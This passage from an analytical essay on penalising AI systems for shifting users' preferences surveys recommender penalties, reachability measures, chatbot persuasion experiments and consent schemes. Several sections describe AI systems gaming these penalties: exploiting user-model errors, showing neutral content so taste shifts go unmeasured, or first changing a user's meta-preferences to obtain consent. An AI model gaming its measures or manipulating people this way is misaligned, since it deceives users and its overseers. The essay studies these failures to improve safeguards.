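Carroll and colleagues emphasise that the penalised systems rank above the unpenalised ones in the estimates, as they do in the true scores. This was a fairly easy test, since the true sums differ by more than 9 points.

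The estimates misrank systems whose scores are closer together. Of the two penalised recommenders, the one trained with the true dynamics has the better true score, but the one trained on the learned model has the better estimated score. This is probably because training on a model also rewards a system for exploiting the model's errors, and the same errors then raise its estimated score.

The estimated distances can also be wrong even when their ranking is correct. In the first row, the estimated distance is less than half the true one. If a reviewer rejected any system with an estimated distance above 4, the first recommender would pass and the second would fail, even though the first moves users slightly further from their natural preferences. Training has the same problem, because the penalty weight β multiplies the distance, not its rank.

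### A distance that depends on what the system shows

Suppose the estimates were perfect. The 2022 formula still compares a user's two sets of preferences only on the items she chooses. Let a recommender move her taste to +60 degrees on the circle when it would otherwise have been at −60. The two tastes are 120 degrees apart, but the measured difference varies with the item:

| Chosen item at | Value to her now | Value to her natural self | Measured difference |
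|---|---|---|---|
| +60 degrees | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 degrees | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −60 degrees | −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |

For an item at 0 degrees, the formula gives zero change. If her natural taste were also at 0, the same item would give 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The recommender would have moved her by 60 degrees, yet subtracting this negative penalty would give it a bonus of 0.5β. Taking the absolute value would remove the bonus but not the zero in the table.

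This design counts only the differences that affect what a person consumes on the platform, which keeps the penalty focused on what the recommender serves and in the same units as engagement. If a feed of cookery videos weakens a viewer's taste for opera, the formula doesn't count the change because the feed contains no opera, even though she may also stop going to the opera house.

The recommender also has some control over how its effect on the user is measured. Once her taste is at +60 degrees, content that suits it perfectly scores 1 − 1.5β per item, while content at 0 degrees, which both of her selves like equally, scores 0.5 with no penalty. When β is above one third, the recommender scores higher by showing the content at 0 degrees, and the change in her taste goes unpenalised.

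A fixed panel of test items would prevent this. If the designer spreads the panel evenly around the circle and averages the absolute differences in value, tastes 120 degrees apart give a distance of 1.10 and tastes 60 degrees apart give 0.64, whatever the recommender shows. Carroll and colleagues say that other formulas could easily replace theirs, and the user model already estimates the user's whole taste. The drawbacks are that a change in someone's taste for opera would add to the distance even on a cookery platform, and that someone has to choose the panel. A panel of mostly crime dramas would barely register a change in musical taste.

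The definition of influence that Carroll and colleagues adopted in 2024 doesn't require choosing which items to measure, because any change in the probabilities of a person's cognitive states counts. But the definition is binary, so it doesn't distinguish a slightly better mood from a conversion to conspiracy theories.

### Which preferences remain open

The reachability measures from the grid worlds depend on which states something can still reach, not on how far it has moved. For a person, unreachability would measure how hard it is to return to her baseline preferences, and relative reachability would measure how many other preferences she has lost access to. Krakovna and colleagues tested these measures only on physical objects, so the examples here are hypothetical.

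Suppose a listener could come to like jazz, folk, opera or rap best, and a system moves her from jazz to folk.

| After the change | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| She could still come to like any of the four | 0 | 0 |
| She could return to jazz, but never to opera or rap | 0 | 0.5 |
| She will never like anything but folk again | 1 | 0.75 |

These figures ignore how long a return would take. With a discount of 0.99 per day, unreachability is about 0.07 if she needs a week to return to jazz and 0.97 if she needs a year. The measures can therefore distinguish a passing enthusiasm from a change that is hard to reverse, even if both move her equally far around the circle of tastes.

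The difficulty is deciding who must be able to bring about the return. In the grid worlds, a state counts as reachable if the *agent* can get there by any policy. If this rule were applied literally to a person, a preference would count as open to her whenever the system could produce it, even by deception. A more manipulative system could produce more preferences, so it would be penalised less for the same change in a person.

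The designer could instead count only the changes that would happen if the system did nothing. But Bob returns to his ordinary state after a single step without conspiracy theories, so with a discount of 0.99 per step, that state has an unreachability of only 0.01 while he is converted, even if the system never gives him that step. Counting only what the person could achieve by her own efforts seems closer to what a designer wants, but it requires a model of those efforts.

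Many harmless changes are also irreversible. Someone who has learned how a detective film ends can't go back to wondering about it, so unreachability gives this change the maximum value of 1. Relative reachability gives it a small value if most other preferences remain reachable. As in the grid worlds, the designer has to decide whether to count gains in reachability. A lesson that makes chemistry a possible interest adds nothing to a measure that counts only losses, but it increases one that uses absolute differences.

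### Satiation, mood and belief

In the 2022 model, a preference is whatever explains a user's behaviour at a given moment. Carroll and colleagues concede that this doesn't capture long-term preferences.

After watching three crime dramas in a row, the viewer who usually picks them three times out of four picks comedies three times out of four. With c at 1, the relative value of the two genres in the model shifts by 2.2, though she is back to crime dramas by the next evening. A penalty based on this model would count being temporarily tired of crime dramas as a change of taste. Mood can have the same effect, for example when a sad listener picks sad songs.

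A change in belief can also change what someone chooses. If an assistant tells a shopper that a manufacturer has recalled a brand of baby food, she stops buying it, but she wants safe food as much as before. Her purchases may look the same as those of a shopper who came to dislike the brand because of an advertisement.

If the measure left out moods and beliefs, a system could keep a user anxious every evening, or mislead her about the alternatives, without penalty as long as her lasting tastes stayed the same. But including them would also penalise the system for comforting her, just as the strict constraint ruled out telling a traveller that her train is late.

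Two tests could help separate these effects. The designer could wait and measure again, since satiation and passing moods fade, but this wouldn't detect an anxiety that fades overnight and returns with each use. The designer could also correct a belief and see whether the person's choices return to what they were.

### Measuring change in people who talk to chatbots

Recent experiments have used questionnaires to measure changes in chatbot users. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate misdeeds, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale of immorality. Each participant then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot instructed to change their judgement, and others with a neutral chatbot.

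Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately afterwards and was 6.81 two weeks later, among the 47 people who returned. Ratings of the cases in the neutral conversations did not change significantly. Participants also rated how severely the wrongdoers deserved to be punished. On the overall index, the effect on these punishment ratings was small at first and had disappeared after two weeks. Someone who asked only about punishment could have concluded that the conversations had no lasting effect.

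The chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's first rating was above the midpoint, and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, which would produce shifts in the same directions even if the chatbot had no effect. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but choosing at random which side the chatbot argued would have been a cleaner test.

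A chatbot can also shift people's answers without trying to persuade them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas and completed part of a values questionnaire after each. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, with instructions that the chatbot should help them think but recommend nothing. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

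The questionnaire also arranges values on a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their scores, because someone who rates everything 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates everything 3. They then compared the change among people who had talked to a chatbot with the change among those who had read the summary:

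effect = (change in the chatbot group) − (change in the reading group)

The chatbot groups moved towards personal goals and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot, the difference was close to zero. The median session lasted 29 minutes, so this moderate effect almost disappeared within half an hour. The comparison group also read AI-written text, so the study measures the added effect of the conversation, not the total effect of using AI.

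Users' impressions were a poor guide to the chatbot's influence in both experiments. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, how favourably people rated the chatbot did not predict the measured shift in their values. Teng's participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one.

These methods work much better for groups than for individuals. In a preliminary study of the short questionnaires that Rahman and colleagues used, the average reliability was 0.76. That implies an error of about half a standard deviation in one person's score, which is as large as the whole effect. The errors largely cancel out in a group of 50, but a penalty on one user's shift would be mostly noise. Questioning the same user repeatedly would reduce the noise, but Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that asking people to reflect on their values can change those values.

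In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user, and a third had neither. Over the study, participants came to find it more acceptable to seek care and friendship from chatbots and to tell them intimate things. Using the third version as the baseline would have missed most of this change, because attitudes also shifted among people who used that version. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how much attitudes would have changed anyway.

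Self-reports and behaviour also differed. In an exploratory analysis, Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of personal disclosures rose faster from day to day in messages from people with the version that remembered them, though these people did not report sharing more than the others.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that researchers should separately record what the system does, how people use it and what happens to them. It cites a four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues in which the version of the chatbot people were given had no significant effect on the measured outcomes, but people who chose to use it more had worse outcomes. A user model trained on ordinary logs could wrongly treat that association as an effect of the chatbot, when people who were already unhappy may have talked to it more. To distinguish between these explanations,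 a platform would have to randomly vary what some of its users receive.

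## Whether a penalty can avoid judging which changes are good

Researchers hoped that impact measures would spare them from judging which changes are good. A designer who could write down everything people value would put it in the reward and need no penalty. The penalty is a safeguard for designers who have left something out, so it shouldn't depend on the same account of human values as the reward, or both may fail together. Relative reachability meets this condition in the case of a vase, because it penalises breaking the vase without the designer having to say what vases are worth.

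A penalty on preference change meets the condition only partly, because it needs an estimate of what people want. When Carroll and his co-authors trained recommenders on their learned user model in 2022, they used that model to compute both the engagement score and the penalty, so a single mistake about users' tastes could distort both. The penalty is still neutral in another sense, because a designer can compute the distance between loving jazz and loving folk without judging which is better.

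### The trainer and the conspiracy theorist

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues argued that this remaining neutrality has a drawback. They compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or leave her tired. Diana doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once energised she does, even for times when she knows she will be tired and won't want them.

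| | Bob | Diana |
|---|---|---|
| State at the start | Ordinary | Tired |
| What the system can do | Show him conspiracy theories | Nudge her to exercise |
| State this produces | Conspiracy theorist | Energised |
| State if the system does nothing | Ordinary | Tired |
| First state's ratings: system acts / does nothing | −100 / 10 | −100 / 10 |
| Second state's ratings: system acts / does nothing | 100 / −100 | 100 / −100 |

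The two cases differ only in their wording, so a rule that uses only the states, actions, probabilities and ratings must give the same result for both. Many people would leave Bob alone but get Diana off the couch, and no such rule can do both. A penalty of β for each step in the second state has this limitation too, since any β large enough to protect Bob also keeps Diana on the couch.

A designer can't avoid the difficulty by using one objective for Bob and another for Diana if a single system has to serve both. Carroll and colleagues imagine a combined problem that starts at random in either Bob's situation or Diana's. The system will treat one of them wrongly whatever objective the designer picks for this combined problem.

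This conclusion depends on judging the two cases differently, and Diana is not the clearest example. Carroll and colleagues say that nudging her may be paternalistic, and they rate leaving her alone as roughly acceptable. Anyone who would leave both Bob and Diana alone can keep a neutral rule. But the argument needs only one convincing pair of cases. One such pair could replace Diana with a man whose depression makes him refuse every suggestion that he see a doctor, but who would be grateful afterwards if an assistant talked him into it. If his ratings matched Diana's, a neutral rule that protected Bob would leave this man untreated.

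### Would a fuller description separate the cases?

One reply is that Bob and Diana look identical only because the model leaves so much out. Conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise doesn't mislead Diana. She may also have chosen to install a trainer. The next morning she may be glad she exercised, whereas Bob may be embarrassed if he stops believing the theories.

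Carroll and colleagues accept that one could call the model incomplete, but they doubt that designers can collect everything relevant, especially in the form of ratings. They think it quite plausible that two situations with the same structure would produce nearly the same learned ratings, even when most people judge them in opposite ways.

The reply refutes the strong claim that nothing could distinguish the cases, but it doesn't make the penalty neutral, because someone still has to decide which of the additional facts matter. Kanwal and Tran propose one such fact in their "epistemic integrity" constraint, under which a system must not increase the expected factual error in beliefs that shape a person's preferences. The constraint would keep the conspiracy theories from Bob and let the trainer nudge Diana.

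The constraint rests on the value judgement that being misled is a bad way to acquire a preference. This is much narrower than a ranking of hobbies or political parties, and Kanwal and Tran keep it narrow by excluding moral disagreement. They also advise caution where reliable evidence is limited. The constraint wouldn't stop a system from pestering someone into a new taste without telling her anything false. Their separate limit on later regret wouldn't help with Bob either, because he has no regrets once converted.

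People's recorded answers raise a similar difficulty. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers how to align AI with moral judgements that shift over time. It separates "legitimate" changes, which a designer should take into account, from "illegitimate" ones, which a designer might ignore. A gradual shift in someone's answers could be legitimate if the person was working out a considered view. The paper suggests reweighting the data for legitimate changes and using noise-resistant training for random fluctuation, but choosing between them requires knowing what caused the shift, which the answers alone may not reveal.

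### Putting the judgement in the task

A defender of neutral penalties can point out that the vase and the omelette posed the same problem. The penalty may count breaking an egg and breaking a vase as equal deviations. The system still makes the omelette because the designer rewarded omelettes, so the designer makes the value judgement when setting the task, and the penalty can stay neutral.

The same method works for Diana. Suppose β is 90 and the trainer earns 20 extra points for every step at which she exercises. The first nudge scores −100 − 90 + 20 = −170, and each later one scores 100 − 90 + 20 = 30, compared with 10 per step for leaving her alone. Nudging her gives a higher total if the interaction lasts at least 11 steps. Bob's platform has no such bonus, so it leaves him alone.

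A trainer has one purpose that its designer can state. Carroll and colleagues agree that a designer can choose a suitable objective for such simple cases, but expect the approach to fail for open-ended systems. Any choice of social media content may influence a user's hobbies, travel plans or politics, and nobody can write a separate bonus for every change that might be welcome. The designer needs a general rule for those changes, and a neutral rule treats them all alike.

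### Giving every version of the person a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose a general rule that avoids ranking a person's possible selves. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the person considers it at least as good as the system's absence:

V_θ(policy) ≥ V_θ(always doing nothing), for every cognitive state θ the person could reach

V_θ is the expected total reward over the interaction, with every step scored using the person's ratings in state θ. Doing nothing always passes the test, since a policy only has to be at least as good as doing nothing. The full objective, *ParetoUD*, therefore also requires the system to choose a policy that is *Pareto efficient* among those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good for every version of the person and better for at least one.

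This has an advantage over real-time reward because it compares each version's score for a policy only with that version's score for inaction, so the designer never has to add ordinary Bob's points to converted Bob's. It also guarantees that the system's existence leaves no version of the person worse off by that version's own standards. None of the other seven objectives in the paper offers that guarantee.

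The guarantee is only as good as the inaction baseline, so it sets a low standard when inaction is harmful. For example, keeping the lonely man dependent on his chat assistant passes the first test if all his possible selves would rather keep the assistant than lose it. It also passes the second if one of those selves prefers it to every alternative.

With a harmless no-op, the objective usually has the opposite fault. Over five steps, ordinary Bob rates inaction at 50. A single exposure to conspiracy theories would lower his total to −60, so he vetoes it. Converted Bob would rate five exposures at 500, but he can't overrule the veto. Diana stays on the couch by the same arithmetic. Derek wants to be a poet, but the unhappy poet he would become vetoes the change.

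These vetoes accumulate quickly because a version of the person counts if any policy has any chance of producing it. Suppose a pupil would rate a chemistry lesson highly both before and after it, but the tutoring system could turn her into someone who hates chemistry by teaching badly. That version of her would rather have no lesson, so she can veto a good lesson even if the tutor would never teach badly. A more capable system can turn people into more kinds of person, so this objective allows it to do less.

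Kanwal and Tran conclude that the objective would often recommend inaction in practice and that robustness alone "collapses alignment into triviality". The definition alone doesn't imply this prediction, which depends on how much people's possible selves disagree. For example, Taylor could become a cook or a teacher, and every possible Taylor would consider either career better than having neither. Inaction therefore fails the second test, and the assistant has to help. But if the future cook prefers cooking and the future teacher prefers teaching, both careers pass, and the objective doesn't determine which one the assistant promotes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is conservative, and add that if a system can do nothing unambiguously good, its designers may need to ask whether to build it at all.

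An example from Carroll and colleagues shows that even unanimous approval can be misleading. The objective allows an assistant to make a man anxious about dehydration so that he drinks two units of water a day instead of one. Each version of him rates his drinking against his own target and has a fixed level of worry, however much he drinks. The versions can all prefer two units to one, but none of their ratings includes the harm of *becoming* more worried. Carroll and colleagues recognise this general limit of their model and suggest letting people directly rate moves from one cognitive state to another.

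### Asking people how they want to change

Such ratings would be a form of *meta-preference*, a preference about one's own preferences. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue that any ethics of preference change has to include meta-preferences. For instance, people may have prejudices they wish they didn't have. The paper also describes *preference-change preferences*, which are about how a preference is changed. Someone might be happy to acquire a taste for opera by learning about it, but object to acquiring it through subliminal messages.

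In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) apply this idea to path-specific objectives and to the penalty that Carroll and his co-authors proposed that year. They think penalising the wrong kind of shift is a promising aim, but object that neither method distinguishes a shift the user welcomes from one she doesn't. For example, one of the two dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. If a recommender changed his taste from −2 to 2, an absolute-difference penalty with an inaction baseline would be 4β at every later step, even though he wanted the change. A penalty that exempted changes he had endorsed would be zero.

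Ashton and Franklin suggest finding out what people endorse by asking for their consent before showing them something likely to change them. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's contents before they watch it. A recommender could also show users the tastes it has inferred, so that someone who watched a few 1970s musicals could say whether they have a real interest in the genre. Asking for consent depends on predicting how an item will affect a particular person, and the user models described earlier have limited accuracy at this.

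It also matters when the system asks for consent. Tired Diana would refuse a nudge and energised Diana would accept it. Likewise, ordinary Bob would refuse and converted Bob would accept. Asking people in those states adds nothing to the ratings the designer already has. To learn more, the system has to ask at some other moment, such as when Diana sets up the trainer, and the designer then has to justify giving that moment authority. Even favouring a calm moment relies on a meta-preference, because some people, as Franklin and colleagues point out, feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional. They add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so somebody has to weigh the two.

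A system that gains from changing people also gains from getting their consent. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could try to change users' meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with permission. They don't know how easy this would be, but they cite work suggesting that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. The smell of a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. The chatbot experiment by Teng and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this stability, since short conversations shifted people's moral judgements for at least two weeks. Moral judgements aren't the same as meta-preferences, but one might expect them to be stable too.

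A designer could add a separate penalty for changing meta-preferences, but it would also need a baseline, with the same options as before. Using people's starting meta-preferences risks lock-in, and using the ones they would have developed without the system requires a no-op. Requiring consent therefore makes manipulation harder, because the system has to change people's meta-preferences as well as their preferences, but it doesn't provide a standard that the system can't influence.

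### Caution where change is the purpose

A neutral penalty is most defensible as a warning. A reviewer who learns that a new recommender shifts users' preferences twice as much as the old one can investigate why, and the designer doesn't have to define manipulation in advance. The reviewer still has to make a value judgement, but judging a particular change with its details available is easier than writing a rule for every possible change. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a similar reason. They note that people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a complete theory of how to treat someone whose preferences change.

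The warning is more useful when a larger share of large changes are bad. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 of a news feed's 1,000 users shift far enough to trigger it, 10 of them because of false claims. The reviewer examines four cases for each bad one. Now suppose that a tutoring service shifts 910 of its 1,000 pupils that far, 900 through good lessons and 10 through false promises about careers. The reviewer examines 91 cases for each bad one and will probably stop reading carefully. Any service that succeeds by changing people will trigger many warnings.

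A neutral penalty is a bigger problem in training, because it gives a tutor that inspires nobody a better score than one that inspires everybody, unless the task reward makes up the difference. In therapy, the measure doesn't distinguish recovery from harm. If a client's fear of crowds would stay at 5 out of 10 without treatment, reducing it to 1 and raising it to 9 are both deviations of 4. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main reason for building an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

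Kanwal and Tran would change the baseline. Their "bounded influence" constraint limits how far a system may move someone's preferences, both at each step and in total, from what they would have been under a reference policy. For an educational system, they suggest that the reference might be a human tutor instead of minimal intervention. The chemistry lesson that raised a pupil's interest by 3 had a total deviation of 15 when the baseline was no tutor. If a human tutor would have raised her interest by 2, the total falls to 5. A limit of 5 would then allow the lesson but rule out teaching nothing, which has a total deviation of 10.

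The new baseline rests on the judgement that a human tutor's influence is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that such choices are normative. They also concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's current path involves addiction, discrimination or violence, because leaving the person alone may do more harm than intervening.

Tutoring and therapy are easier cases than a news feed because people usually say what change they want. A designer could exempt that change and keep a neutral penalty on everything else, just as the permission lists for email agents exempted what the user asked for. The therapy chatbot could reduce the client's fear of crowds without penalty, but would lose reward if it also changed her politics or made her dependent on it.

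The exemption works best when the goal stays the same, as it might in treatment for a fear of crowds. But a client who starts therapy because she wants to argue less with her husband may realise that she wants to leave him. Under a list written at the first session, this would be a deviation, and the chatbot would have a reason to keep her to her original goal. To update the list, the designer would have to ask her again, after months of conversations with the chatbot that may have influenced her answer.
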